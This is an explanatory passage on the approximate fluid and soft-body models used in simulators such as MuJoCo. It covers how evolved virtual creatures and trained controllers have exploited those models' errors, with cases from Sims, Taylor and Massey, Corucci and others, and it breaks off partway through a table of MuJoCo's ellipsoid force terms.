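# How evolved creatures and trained controllers exploit approximate models of fluids and soft bodies

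## Fluids, soft bodies and the approximations used to simulate them

Researchers who want a robot to swim, a wing to carry weight or a soft gripper to hold an object often leave much of the design to a computer. A program generates bodies, shapes or controllers, a simulator predicts how each would perform, and the program keeps whatever scores best. Simulators of water, air and soft material are approximate, sometimes extremely so, and a design can score well because of the approximation.

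In Gymnasium's *Swimmer*, a standard test problem for learning algorithms, the swimmer is a chain of three rigid links in a two-dimensional pool, with a motor at each of its two joints. The learning program sets the two motor torques 25 times per simulated second, for 40 seconds. Its reward is the forward speed of the front tip minus a small penalty for large torques, so the total score is effectively the distance covered. The simulated water exerts only friction on the links and stays still when they move through it, whereas a real fish moves forward by pushing water backward.

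The problem runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics, whose developers made that choice deliberately. MuJoCo's *Fluid forces* explains that a proper fluid simulation would be too slow for the simulator's intended uses, so MuJoCo instead offers two "stateless" models, which keep no record of how the fluid is moving.

### How a fluid pushes on a body

Drag is the force that opposes a body's motion through a fluid. Part of it is friction from fluid sliding past the surface. The rest is pressure, which is higher in front of a blunt or fast body than behind it because the body pushes fluid aside. Lift is the part of the fluid's force on the body that acts at right angles to the motion. It holds aircraft up, and it propels a fish because the lift on its sideways-sweeping tail points partly forward. A wing's lift depends on circulation, the net swirl of air around the wing. The lift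 per metre of span is $\rho u \Gamma$, where $\rho$ is the density of the fluid, $u$ the wing's speed through it and $\Gamma$ the circulation.

A body that accelerates in a fluid also accelerates the fluid around it, so it behaves as if it had more mass. This extra mass is called added mass. For a sphere, MuJoCo's ellipsoid formula gives an added mass of half the mass of the displaced fluid. The effect is large in water, where a ball of the same density as the water needs 50% more force to accelerate from rest at a given rate than it would without added mass.

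A wake is the moving fluid that a body leaves behind. A cruising fish leaves a trail of vortices that spin in alternating directions. A wake can also act on the body that made it or on other bodies. An insect wing that reverses at the end of its stroke flies into air it has just stirred up, and a fish in a school swims through the wakes of its neighbours.

How much each of these effects matters depends mostly on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow:

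$$Re = \frac{\rho v L}{\eta}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $L$ the size of the body and $\eta$ the viscosity. An *E. coli* bacterium is about 2 micrometres long and swims at about 30 micrometres per second, which gives a Reynolds number near $6\times10^{-5}$. If it stops swimming it halts almost at once, since it has next to no inertia to coast on. For a fruit fly there are fresh measurements. Williams, Viola and colleagues (2026), in *Small insects actively respond to updrafts*, filmed flies in still air whose wings, 2.3 mm long, beat 243 times a second through an arc of 113 degrees. They calculated a Reynolds number of 76 for the wing, or about 96 once they added the fly's own flight speed. Ventéjou, Métivet and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Scaling Laws for a Generic Swimmer Model*, put fish between $10^3$ and $10^6$, and *A Review on Fish Swimming and Bird/Insect Flight* (2010) gives about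 $10^8$ for whales. (The fly's figure uses the width of the wing and the fish's the length of the body, so the two are not strictly comparable. Over a span of twelve orders of magnitude this hardly matters.)

Anyone choosing a force model has to care about this number, because the drag law itself changes with it. Ventéjou and colleagues derive three regimes:

- At low Reynolds numbers viscosity dominates and drag is proportional to speed. For a sphere of radius $r$ this is Stokes's law, $6\pi\eta r v$.
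- At intermediate values most of the resistance arises in the boundary layer, the thin skin of sheared fluid next to the body. The viscous stress there is about $\eta v/\delta$, where the thickness $\delta$ shrinks as $L/\sqrt{Re}$, and the drag therefore grows as $v^{3/2}$.
- At high values pressure dominates and drag grows as $v^2$.

Doubling the speed multiplies the drag by 2, about 2.8 or 4, depending on the Reynolds number. In simulations of an ellipsoidal swimmer, the transitions between these drag laws occurred near Reynolds numbers of 20 and 1,000, though the exact values depend on the body's shape. Vortices trailed the swimmer at a Reynolds number of 960 but not at 0.1. A fruit fly's wing, at 76, falls between the two transitions, where neither the linear nor the quadratic drag law is reliable.

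### Why simulators rarely solve the full flow

The Navier–Stokes equations are Newton's second law for a viscous fluid. For each small parcel they balance mass times acceleration against the push of pressure, the friction with neighbouring parcels and any outside force, such as the stroke of a fin:

$$\rho \frac{D\mathbf{v}}{Dt} = -\nabla p + \nabla\cdot\big(2\eta\,\mathbf{E}\big) + \mathbf{f}$$

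The term $\mathbf{E}$ measures how fast the parcel deforms. For water, the parcel's volume must also stay constant. Nobody has a formula for the solution except in a few simple cases, so a program divides space into cells and updates the velocity and pressure in every cell at each small time step.

The number of cells gets large quickly. In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* (2026), a three-dimensional fish swims at a Reynolds number of 1,000, which is low for a fish, and a fixed tank at the working resolution takes about 151 million fluid cells. Simulating only a small box of water that travels with the fish reduces this to about 4.7 million. Faster or bigger swimmers need more cells because the boundary layer thins as $1/\sqrt{Re}$. Raising the Reynolds number a hundredfold makes the layer ten times thinner, so a uniform grid needs a thousand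 times as many cells to resolve it equally well. Practical solvers reduce this increase by refining the grid only near the body.

That is practical when an engineer is checking one finished design, but an automatic search needs thousands or millions of trials. In *SWIM*, Wang, Yılmaz and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humans to swim, using 10 million samples per controller. A sample is roughly one decision by the controller together with its result. They also measured how quickly different fluid models produced samples. MuJoCo's simpler stateless model produced 2,194 a second, their own coarse particle fluid 1,023, and a high-resolution particle fluid 5. At those rates, 10 million samples take about 76 minutes, 2.7 hours and 23 days. The whole study trained 276 controllers, which would have taken about 17 years of computing with the high-resolution fluid.

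The middle figure shows that moving water now takes only about twice as long to simulate as still water, for a coarse fluid on a fast graphics processor. An established particle solver on a 24-core conventional processor ran at 65 samples a second.

### The range of models, from cheap to costly

A per-surface drag model divides the body's surface into flat faces and computes a resisting force on each one from that face's own motion. In the simplest version the force is

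$$\mathbf{F} = -k\,A\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{n})\,\mathbf{n}$$

where $A$ is the area of the face, $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity, $\mathbf{n}$ the direction it points in and $k$ a constant. Karl Sims used a rule of this kind for the swimming creatures he evolved in 1994. The coupling is one-way: the fluid pushes the body, but the body does not set the fluid in motion. The simpler model in MuJoCo is a close relative. It treats each rigid part as a box, and sums a drag that grows with the square of the speed and a Stokes term for slow motion. Models of this sort leave out the movement of the fluid and everything that follows from it, including added mass, wakes and the shelter that one limb gives another.

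Quasi-steady models are the usual next step, above all for wings. They take the force at each instant to be what steady motion at the same speed and angle would give:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 S\,C_L(\alpha), \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 S\,C_D(\alpha)$$

$S$ is the wing's area and $\alpha$ is the angle at which it meets the air. The coefficients $C_L$ and $C_D$ come from experiments or more detailed calculations. *Scalability of resonant motor-driven flapping wing propulsion systems* uses formulas of this type for hovering robots to balance accuracy and simplicity. Modellers usually let the coefficients depend only on the wing's shape and angle. This is doubtful for the smallest insects, because according to *Swimming in the Air*, the coefficients vary strongly at Reynolds numbers below about 40 and so change continuously within a single stroke. Even with perfect coefficients, a quasi-steady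 model leaves out the history of the motion, so lift appears without delay and the wing never meets its own wake.

MuJoCo's second fluid model, which its developers built with insect flight in mind, is slightly more detailed. It approximates each part by an ellipsoid and adds up drag, added mass and two kinds of lift, one from the angle of the body and one from its spin. Users can tune five coefficients. The fluid still has no state, so the model calculates added mass from a formula without simulating the fluid's motion.

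Inviscid models do let the fluid move, and drop its viscosity. For large swimmers this is less reckless than it sounds. The boundary layer on most adult fish is so thin that, as *A Review on Fish Swimming and Bird/Insect Flight* explains, one can neglect its thickness when calculating thrust and power. An inviscid model leaves out skin friction and the viscous process by which flow breaks away from a surface, so the modeller has to add vortices by rule. (The best-known rule is the Kutta condition, which requires the flow to leave a sharp trailing edge smoothly.)

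Simulating full viscous flow means solving the Navier–Stokes equations around the moving body, normally with two-way coupling, in which the program computes how the body and fluid move each other. Such a solver leaves out whatever is smaller than its cells, which at high Reynolds numbers includes much of the turbulence. Airfoil designers usually add a turbulence model to approximate the average effect of the missing eddies. A simulation can also simplify the animal instead of the water. Ventéjou and colleagues solved the full three-dimensional equations for Reynolds numbers from $10^{-5}$ to $10^4$, but modeled the fish as a rigid ellipsoid. In place of a beating tail, it has paired forces and torques, with one of each pair acting on the body and the other on the water behind it.

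Particle methods track pieces of material as they move, while grid solvers compute the flow in fixed cells. Wang and colleagues chose a particle method for its speed, and accept that such methods are generally less accurate than grids at computing the forces between fluid and solid. Soft bodies need similar techniques because materials such as rubber, flesh and dough deform throughout. A program may represent a soft body as small masses joined by springs, or use the material point method, which represents the material as particles and computes the forces on a background grid. These methods leave out detail finer than the spacing of the particles or cells, which can include the thin zone where a soft gripper touches an object.

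A surrogate model can replace any of the expensive methods. It is a fast approximation, often a neural network, fitted to the output of a slower solver, and its predictions are unreliable for motions unlike those in the fitting data.

A model that takes little compute can still be accurate if the effects it omits are small for the motions being simulated. Stokes's law, for example, is very accurate for a small bead sinking in honey but would be badly wrong for a tuna. Once a search picks the motions, the modeller no longer controls whether the omitted effects stay small.

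### Three kinds of search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs. A program simulates each design and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then copies the better designs with random changes, sometimes mixing two parents, and repeats the cycle for many generations. The method needs only the score from the simulator, and it can change a body's shape as easily as its movement.

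Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, usually a neural network, that maps the body's current state to an action. After each action, the simulator returns a new state and a reward. The training program adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and a factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 discounts later rewards. In practice, it makes actions that led to high reward more likely, which takes a great many samples.

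Gradient-based optimization calculates how a slight change in each design parameter would change the score, then adjusts all the parameters together to improve it. With thousands of parameters, it can need far fewer simulations than the other two methods, but it requires derivatives of the simulation. These are easy to get when the force is a short formula and much harder to get from a full flow solver.

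### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a behaviour or shape whose score in simulation depends on an error of the simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 first-hand accounts from researchers, describes a clear case with soft robots. The simulator chose its time step from the number of cells in a robot's body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells, and the steps were then so long that the robots' undersides sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program corrected the overlap with an upward force, and the added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor, which no real robot could do.

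A badly chosen objective produces similar-looking results but needs a different remedy. Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims first rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A more accurate simulator would not have helped, because a real tower also gains speed as it topples. The score did not measure what Sims wanted, and he fixed the problem by letting each body settle before the measurement began.

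Other strange results are simply good solutions. In one project, researchers used an evolutionary program to search for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of foot contact times. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution because it meets the stated task without exploiting a fault in the simulator. Strangeness is therefore poor evidence of an exploit, which can also produce a natural-looking gait.

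The line is harder to draw with fluids than these stories suggest. The soft robots exploited a fault that a programmer could find and repair. A per-surface drag model may have no such fault. Its code does exactly what the programmer intended, but the formula doesn't fully match how water behaves. Swimmers can also depend on that error to different degrees. If a stroke carries a swimmer ten body lengths in the model and six in a tank, the creature can swim, but part of its score comes from the error.

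## Evolving swimmers and flyers with drag computed surface by surface

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims produced the best-known creatures evolved under a per-surface drag model. Each is a branching structure of rigid blocks connected by powered joints. Its genes form a graph in which each node describes a block's size, joint and control circuitry, and each link describes where the next block attaches. A node can link back to itself, so a single node can produce a long tail or four identical flippers. The circuits read the joint angles, pass them through simple functions such as sums, sine waves and memory, and send forces to the joints. Sims limited each joint's strength by the cross-section of the blocks it connects, much as a thicker muscle pulls harder.

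To simulate water in this world, Sims turned off gravity and applied the simplest per-surface drag to every exposed face. Only a face's normal velocity, the part perpendicular to the face, creates drag, so sliding along the face creates none.

Each test lasted perhaps ten seconds and scored creatures on swimming speed. Sims measured distance from the starting point to discourage circling, and gave extra weight to the final phase to discourage relying on a single initial push. He typically used a population of 300, let the best fifth survive each generation and ran 50 to 100 generations. Most of the winners were simple paddlers and tail-waggers. Others had sculling limbs, a pair of flippers or many flippers, and several were long water snakes that moved in sine waves.

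They look like swimmers because the drag rule gets one important thing right. A flat paddle is much harder to push face-on than edge-on, so a creature can gain ground by pushing with the flat of a limb and bringing it back on edge. The rule is less faithful about speed, because its force grows in proportion to speed, and for anything the size of a water snake it should grow roughly with the square. (Nor does the rule really suit bacteria, which feel a good deal of friction along their sides.)

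### Which of the early exploits involved the fluid

Sims warned that evolution would inevitably find and use any bug in his physics code that leaked energy, and even round-off errors. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) points to a reel of outtakes in which creatures had found unexpected ways to cheat.

In one case, creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them. In real physics this can't work on its own, because the blow pushes the paddle and the rest of the body in opposite directions and the two pushes cancel. Sims's program had a bug in how it handled momentum, so each blow gave the creature a net push. This exploit is documented, but it didn't depend on the drag approximation. The creature would have moved just as well in empty space, and a perfect fluid solver would not have fixed the bug.

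A later rebuild of Sims's system provides a fuller list of failures. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, evolved similar creatures on ordinary PCs, using cylinders with rounded ends instead of blocks. The water resisted each cylinder with a force proportional to the square of its velocity perpendicular to its long axis. They had to deal with three kinds of unwanted creature:

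- Some gave one hard push at the start and then coasted to a halt. They beat the mostly useless creatures of the first generations, and the population often got stuck with them.
- Some began the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming.
- Some moved so violently that the physics engine, which advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds, accumulated errors until the body parts flew off in random directions.

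The coasting and unfolding creatures exposed a poor objective, since a real body can also coast and unfold. The exploding creatures depended on a simulation error in how the engine held joints together. To deal with this error, Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and aborted any creature that caused too many.

Their drag formula, though, would let a straight chain of cylinders glide lengthwise forever, because a cylinder sliding along its own axis has no perpendicular velocity and so meets no resistance from the water. A large proportion of the swimmers that evolved were snake-like. Eels and water snakes also do well in real water, so one would expect snake-like bodies from an accurate model too, and their shape alone doesn't show that the swimmers exploited the formula. The one-push creatures soon stopped, so they, at least, weren't gliding without drag.

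### Adding resistance along the surface

The obvious repair is to charge for sliding as well. Michael Sfakiotakis and Dimitris Tsakiris used a formula of this kind in their work on *SIMUUN*, a simulation environment for snake-like robots and animals. Johnson, Philippides and Husbands (2019), in *Simulating soft-bodied swimmers with particle-based physics*, give it in a two-dimensional form. Each face feels one force along its surface and another at right angles to it:

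$$F_T = -\lambda_T\,\mathrm{sgn}(v_T)\,v_T^2, \qquad F_N = -\lambda_N\,\mathrm{sgn}(v_N)\,v_N^2$$

Here $v_T$ and $v_N$ are the tangential and normal parts of the face's velocity, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ is the sign, which makes the force oppose the motion. Each coefficient is $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho C l$, where $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $C$ is a constant that depends on shape, and $l$ is the length of the face (or its area in three dimensions). Johnson and colleagues set $\lambda_N = 10\lambda_T$, which is roughly right for some swimming animals.

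The difference between the two coefficients is what drives an undulating body forward. Take a segment that sits at an angle $\theta$ to the direction of travel and sweeps sideways at speed $w$, before the body has picked up any forward speed. Its normal velocity is $w\cos\theta$ and its tangential velocity is $w\sin\theta$. Adding up the forward parts of the two forces gives

$$F_{\text{forward}} = w^2 \sin\theta\cos\theta\,\big(\lambda_N\cos\theta - \lambda_T\sin\theta\big)$$

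At 45 degrees, the thrust is proportional to $\lambda_N - \lambda_T$. If $\lambda_N$ is 10 times $\lambda_T$, leaving out the tangential force, as Sims did, raises the thrust by only about 11%.

The effect on resistance is much larger. A straight body one metre long and five centimetres square, gliding lengthwise, has front and back faces with a combined area of 50 square centimetres and sides with an area of 2,000. If the sides resist a tenth as strongly per unit of area, they add as much resistance as another 200 square centimetres of front and back would. A model with only normal drag therefore includes only a fifth of the total resistance. The missing share would be smaller for a big, fast swimmer, whose skin friction is weak compared with pressure drag, but the model would still reward a search for making the body longer and thinner, with almost no penalty.

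The formula also introduces an error by squaring the two velocities separately. If the two coefficients are equal, the fluid should have no preferred direction and the force should point directly against the motion. The formula instead gives a forward force when $\theta$ is between 0 and 45 degrees, and a backward one between 45 and 90. If the coefficients are close together, a simulated body could get thrust from this error alone, as long as its segments stay at shallow angles.

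In a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, Sfakiotakis and Tsakiris restrict their model to "the inviscid swimming of elongated animals". They exclude microorganisms such as nematodes, for which viscosity dominates, and the more sophisticated ways in which fish swim. The model's stated scope therefore includes a lamprey-like robot but not a tuna-like one. Unless this limit is built into an evolutionary search over bodies, the search may leave the model's scope, for example by starting with an eel and ending with a flapping disc. According to Johnson and colleagues, other researchers who evolved swimmers, including Joachimczak's group and the team of Schramm and Sendhoff, adopted the same model.

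Sand is the one medium in which this style of modeling has agreed well with a physical robot. In 2007 Sfakiotakis, Tsakiris and Karakasiliotis, in *Polychaete-like Pedundulatory Robotic Locomotion*, built a five-segment robot modeled on a marine worm and ran it over fine seashore sand. They first dragged a single segment across the sand and measured the friction in both directions. The force barely depended on speed, so their simulation used constant friction instead of the quadratic law, again with separate normal and tangential coefficients. When the robot's side paddles were inactive, its stride length agreed well with the simulation and grew in the same way as the body wave got larger.

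That success is probably due partly to the medium, since sand that a robot has pushed aside mostly stays put, whereas water keeps moving. The researchers also measured their coefficients on the actual robot. The ratio between the coefficients largely determines which way an undulating body travels, so a researcher who guesses it could get a swimmer that goes backward in the tank. When sideways resistance is much the larger, as for an eel, the body moves against the direction of its wave. The robot on sand had slightly less resistance sideways than lengthwise (0.463 against 0.518), and it travelled in the same direction as its wave.

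### Other swimmers in still water

Several groups made up their own rule. Jeffrey Ventrella's *Sexual Swimmers* (1996) are jointed line segments that evolved in a two-dimensional world without an explicit fitness score. The fluid is fixed in place and exerts a force on each moving segment proportional to the sine of the angle between the segment and its velocity. The sine is largest when the segment moves broadside and zero when it moves lengthwise, so this is close to Sims's rule in two dimensions. Both paddling and undulating propel the swimmers. Outside forces cannot change the shape of the body, so the water never slows a limb's bending, an advantage no animal has. Swimmers do use energy according to the total force they exert on the water, which at least discourages frantic movement. Ventrella's account describes no swimmer that depended on either the simplified fluid or the unimpeded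 bending.

By far the most careful body model in this line of work belongs to Corucci, Cheney and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*. Their creatures consist of small soft cubes, or voxels, linked by flexible beams. Some of the voxels swell and shrink in a regular rhythm, and the rest are passive. The simulator handles large deformations of the body accurately. For the water, they stretched a skin of triangular facets over the voxels and applied a drag force to each one:

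$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, C_d\, A\, v_n^2$$

Here $v_n$ is the facet's normal speed, and the drag coefficient $C_d$ is 1.5. The model has no tangential force or added mass, and the fluid never moves. Johnson and colleagues point out that the fluid models for virtual swimmers had hardly changed since Sims, even as the bodies became far more sophisticated.

Corucci and colleagues rewarded distance travelled and penalized both the number of voxels and the share of them that were active. They repeated the search with five materials, ranging in stiffness from 0.001 to 10 megapascals, with 15 runs of 5,000 generations for each. In water, the softest creatures went furthest. On land, the softest collapsed under their own weight, and performance improved with stiffness up to 1 megapascal.

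Corucci and colleagues found that their result for water didn't quite fit the biology. Flexibility helps real swimmers, but measurements often associate stiffer appendages with more thrust, so the marked advantage of very soft bodies in the simulation looks too strong. They limited all their conclusions to their simulated world. They also explained that the simulation cannot produce a fish because it lacks vortices. It lacks added mass too, so it cannot produce a squid, which moves by squirting water out of a muscular chamber called the mantle. At every stiffness, the creatures that evolved were vaguely jellyfish-like and beat their appendages against the water.

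Some of the fastest swimmers evolved something like a mantle, but open at both ends. Squeezing a closed mantle produces no jet in this fluid, and its front adds drag, so evolution removed the front and left a tube. This is a documented case of evolution adapting a body to the lack of a physical effect in the model. It is less certain whether the tube also inflates the score. The model applies drag to the inside walls of a hollow body as it does to the outside, as if each inner facet met undisturbed water. In one flapping creature that Corucci and colleagues illustrate, the visible drag forces all come from the inner surface. Real water in a cavity partly travels with the body, so those walls would have less to push against, and water flowing through the tube would also cause friction along its sides. The direction of each error is fairly clear, but the net effect on speed is unknown without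 a simulation of moving water.

Another odd result came from the stiffest material, where some of the best swimmers got their thrust from fast vibrations produced by making parts of their own bodies collide. That sounds a lot like Sims's paddles, but it needn't be the same thing. A vibrating body can push against the water legitimately, for instance with fast and slow strokes under a quadratic drag law. The collision code could also be adding energy. Corucci and colleagues don't trace the cause, so the behaviour is suspicious but not a documented error.

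In 2007 Usami revisited Sims's swimmers using a hydrodynamic simulation, in which the water moves along with the creature. This motion of the water turned out to be indispensable to swimming. The physical properties of water also strictly limited which body structures could swim. Usami remarked that Sims had not always described his simulation conditions and results in detail, which makes it hard to rerun one of the 1994 creatures exactly and compare speeds. The finding therefore concerns how such creatures swim, not how many of Sims's winners would have failed in the hydrodynamic simulation.

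A swimmer in real water gains forward momentum by giving the water backward momentum. The next stroke meets water that is already moving backward, which resists the limb less. A per-surface model treats the water as at rest again immediately after each push, so a limb that beats ten times a second in the same spot meets still water every time.

### Flyers

Flying is harder to evolve than swimming, because a creature without buoyancy has to support its weight continuously, and a small loss of balance ends in a crash. Drag alone also models a wing poorly, since a bird stays up mostly through lift. *Evolving Physically Simulated Flying Creatures for Efficient Cruising* (Shim and Kim, 2006) keeps the surface-by-surface approach but adds a lift force to each surface.

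Their creatures have a cylindrical body and a tail, and their wings are built like those of a bat or a hang glider: a skeleton of jointed rods with thin triangular films stretched between them. The program divides each triangle into patches. It takes the air to be at rest and works out each patch's airspeed and angle $\alpha$ from the patch's own motion, then applies quasi-steady lift and drag with these coefficients:

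$$C_L = 2\pi\,\frac{AR}{AR+2}\,\alpha, \qquad C_D = 0.1 + \frac{C_L^2}{\pi\,AR}$$

$AR$ is the aspect ratio, the square of the wingspan divided by the wing area, which is high for long narrow wings. The formulas include it because air leaks around the tips of a real wing and reduces its lift. They therefore account for the average effect of a wake, which makes the model considerably better than one with drag alone. At steep angles, Shim and Kim replaced the formulas with curves in which lift drops sharply, as it does when a real wing stalls.

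The genes set the wing's structure, the position of its root and the rhythm of each joint. Shim and Kim evolved three weight classes separately, from 20 grams to 50 kilograms. Each run held 400 creatures at a time on a grid, where neighbours mated. The score rewarded staying aloft and flying forward, and penalized vertical acceleration, angular acceleration and using a lot of torque.

They put a good many restrictions on the search, and most of them reveal where it would otherwise have gone:

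- The creatures' motors had no explicit limit on torque, so a flyer could have reached absurd speeds by beating its wings with what Shim and Kim call "superpower". They gave no reward for speed beyond the one at which a bird of that build would need the least power.
- Rewarding flight time favoured gliders that never moved a joint and slowly sank. Every creature therefore had to have at least one joint that oscillated.
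- Creatures whose wings clapped together lost half their score.
- Wing loading, the weight carried per unit of wing area, had to remain within a range taken from real flying animals. So did the aspect ratio.

The glider reflects a problem with the objective, since a real glider would also stay up for a while. Superpower is an error in the muscle model. Neither depends on the aerodynamic formulas.

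The resulting flyers beat their wings smoothly, and some folded them on the upstroke. The largest of the twelve that Shim and Kim describe in detail weighed 18 kilograms, had a wingspan of 5.5 metres and flew at 15 metres a second with one beat per second. As a check on realism, they calculated each creature's Strouhal number:

$$St = \frac{fA}{U}$$

The Strouhal number is $fA/U$, where $f$ is the wingbeat frequency, $A$ is the vertical distance the wingtip covers in a stroke and $U$ is the forward speed. Animals that cruise efficiently, in water or air, tend to have Strouhal numbers between 0.2 and 0.4. Shim and Kim conclude that their creatures have a similar range to real birds, whose values are toward the low end.

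The agreement is looser than that suggests, since the creatures' Strouhal numbers run from 0.095 to 0.241 and only two of the twelve reach 0.2. The check is also partly circular, because the score pulled each creature toward a speed calculated from a model of bird flight, leaving only frequency and amplitude free to vary. The usual explanation for the range is that a vortex forms fully by the end of each stroke. Shim and Kim acknowledge that their simulated air has no vortices, and suggest that the coefficients and scoring rules push the creatures into the same range indirectly. If so, a Strouhal number in that range is weak evidence that the forces are right.

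Shim and Kim list the weights and wingspans of about 50 bird species, which can be compared with those of the evolved creatures. Their smallest class includes a 49-gram flyer with a span of 93 centimetres, whereas a 35-gram storm petrel spans 40 centimetres and an 88-gram starling 38. All four of the heavy creatures they describe have a wing loading between 0.515 and 0.532 grams per square centimetre, just above the permitted minimum of 0.5. Without that limit, the search would evidently have produced still larger wings. The likely reason is that the films in the model weigh nothing and never bend, so extra wing area is far less of a burden than it would be for a bird. This is an inference from the design of the model, as Shim and Kim did not test heavier or flexible films.

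They do list the effects that their air model omits, including unsteady aerodynamics and any interaction between wing segments. Leaving out this interaction makes possible an exploit that nobody seems to have reported, in water or in air.

### Plates that should shelter each other

Suppose a creature's paddle is a thin square plate, ten centimetres on a side, which it pushes face-on through water at half a metre per second. Using the drag coefficient of Corucci and colleagues, the force on the front face is

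$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1000 \times 1.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.5^2 \approx 1.9 \text{ newtons}$$

Suppose ten such plates are lined up one behind the other, a few millimetres apart, and pushed at the same speed. The model gives a total drag of 19 newtons, ten times that of one plate, because its formula depends only on each plate's area and velocity. (Counting the rear faces as well would double both figures and leave the ratio at ten.) In real water, most of the liquid in the narrow gaps would move along with the plates, so the stack would behave much like a solid block with the same front and have roughly the drag of one plate.

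A search could exploit this. To produce the same thrust of 1.9 newtons, the stack needs to slip backward through the water at only about 0.16 metres per second instead of 0.5. The power lost to the water is force times slip speed, so it falls from about 0.9 watts to 0.3. Under Sims's linear rule, the power loss would fall tenfold. On the return stroke, the creature can turn the stack on edge, and a model with only normal drag then computes drag on little more than the thin edges of the plates.

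This is a prediction from the formula. None of the studies of evolved swimmers and flyers described here reports a creature that stacked surfaces for this purpose, perhaps partly because of the limits on the creatures' bodies. Taylor and Massey, for example, usually allowed four to ten body parts, too few for a ten-plate paddle and a body to attach it to. The closest evolved candidates are the Sims swimmers that used many similar flippers, since each flipper received its full force regardless of its neighbours. But no one has published how far apart those flippers were or how they would behave in moving water, and flippers that are far enough apart hardly shelter each other anyway.

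In *Artificial flying creature by flapping* (2010), Furukawa, Morinaga and colleagues at Hokkaido University built flyers that stay up on drag alone. Their flat wings beat down faster than they come up, and the program computes the air's resistance on each small piece of wing from that piece's speed. An evolutionary search tuned a small neural network to keep a two-winged flyer level, scoring each network by the height the flyer gained. The researchers then joined copies of this unit by hand, with their existing controllers, into flyers with eight, twelve and 24 wings, all of which flew.

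In the 24-winged version, twelve pairs of wings beat one behind another, and each wing gets the lift it would have alone. Real wings that close together would disturb each other's air. The simulated flight therefore depends on the same error as the stacked plates, but the number of wings wasn't chosen by a search, so evolution didn't discover this exploit.

Furukawa and colleagues also compared their drag rule with a flow solver, using a single rectangular plate tilted in steps of 15 degrees in a steady stream. The textbook coefficient of 2.0 gave too much pressure, and they got a good fit by lowering it to 1.15. Anyone who uses a per-surface model should probably make this kind of correction, but it can't fix the error for the stack, because the rule gives ten plates ten times the drag of one plate whatever the coefficient.

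## Checking forces from a fluid that never moves

The error for stacked plates comes from treating each plate as if it moved through undisturbed water. More elaborate force formulas can rest on the same assumption, and MuJoCo's two built-in fluid models do. Users turn these models on by setting the medium's density and viscosity. MuJoCo's documentation calls both "phenomenological", meaning that their formulas imitate the forces on real bodies without deriving them from the flow. The fluid exerts forces on bodies but isn't affected by them, and any wind the user adds has a single constant velocity that a wing can't slow or deflect.

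### A box in place of the body

The simpler of the two is the inertia model, which works from a body's mass and moments of inertia and ignores its visible shape. It finds the uniform rectangular box that would have the same mass $M$ and the same inertia $I$ about each axis. The box's half-width along $x$ is

$$r_x = \sqrt{\frac{3}{2M}\,(I_{yy}+I_{zz}-I_{xx})}$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. The force along each axis $i$ of the box, with $j$ and $k$ as the other two axes, is then

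$$f_i = -2\rho\, r_j r_k\,|v_i|\,v_i \;-\; 6\pi\beta\, r_{eq}\,v_i$$

The first term is quadratic drag on the face that leads the way, with a drag coefficient of 1. The second is Stokes's law for a sphere whose radius $r_{eq}$ is the average of the three half-widths, and $\beta$ is the viscosity. Two similar terms slow the body's rotation. (The documentation calls $\beta$ the kinematic viscosity and gives $0.89\times10^{-4}$ for water. Stokes's law needs the dynamic viscosity, which is ten times that number in SI units, so it is safer to look the value up elsewhere.)

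Because the box comes from the inertia, two balls with identical surfaces can get different drag. A thin hollow shell of radius $R$ has a box with half-width $R$. A solid ball of the same radius has more of its mass near the centre, so its box has a half-width of $0.775R$. The shell therefore gets 67% more quadratic drag. A search that could move ballast toward the middle of a limb could reduce the limb's drag without changing its surface.

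The box also makes the drag on a solid ball depend on which way the ball moves. The ball's box is a cube, and because a ball has no preferred direction, the cube lines up with whatever coordinate axes the program has attached to the body. Suppose the ball moves at a speed $v$ high enough for the quadratic term to dominate, and let $F_0$ be the drag when it moves along one of those axes. When it moves along the cube's long diagonal at the same speed, each component of its velocity is $v/\sqrt{3}$, so each component of the force is $F_0/3$. The total drag is then $F_0/\sqrt{3}$, which is 42% less.

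At other angles the force doesn't point straight back. If the ball moves in the plane of two axes, at an angle $\theta$ to one of them, the force across its path is

$$F_{\text{side}} = F_0\,\sin\theta\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta-\sin\theta)$$

At 22.5 degrees, the sideways force is about 19% of $F_0$ and pushes the ball away from the nearer axis. A real ball that isn't spinning has the same average drag whichever way it is turned, and no steady sideways force.

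A swimmer could in principle row with such a ball by pushing backward with a face of the invisible cube leading and returning with a corner leading. At equal speeds, the push would be 1.73 times the resistance on the return stroke. This follows from the formula, but no published study reports a creature that does it. The swimmer would need a round hand or foot on a joint that lets the controller choose its orientation, which is a fairly ordinary design.

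### Five terms for an ellipsoid

MuJoCo's ellipsoid model adds up five forces, and a simulated fruit fly has since learned to fly with it.

| Term | Force on the body | Adjustable coefficients and defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Added mass | $-\mathbf{m}_A\circ\dot{\mathbf{v}} + (\mathbf{m}_A\circ\mathbf{v})\times\boldsymbol{\omega}$ | none |
| Drag | $-\rho\,[\,C_b A_p + C_s(A_{\max}-A_p)\,]\,v\,\mathbf{v}$ | blunt $C_b$ = 0.5, slender $C_s$ = 0.25, angular = 1.5 |
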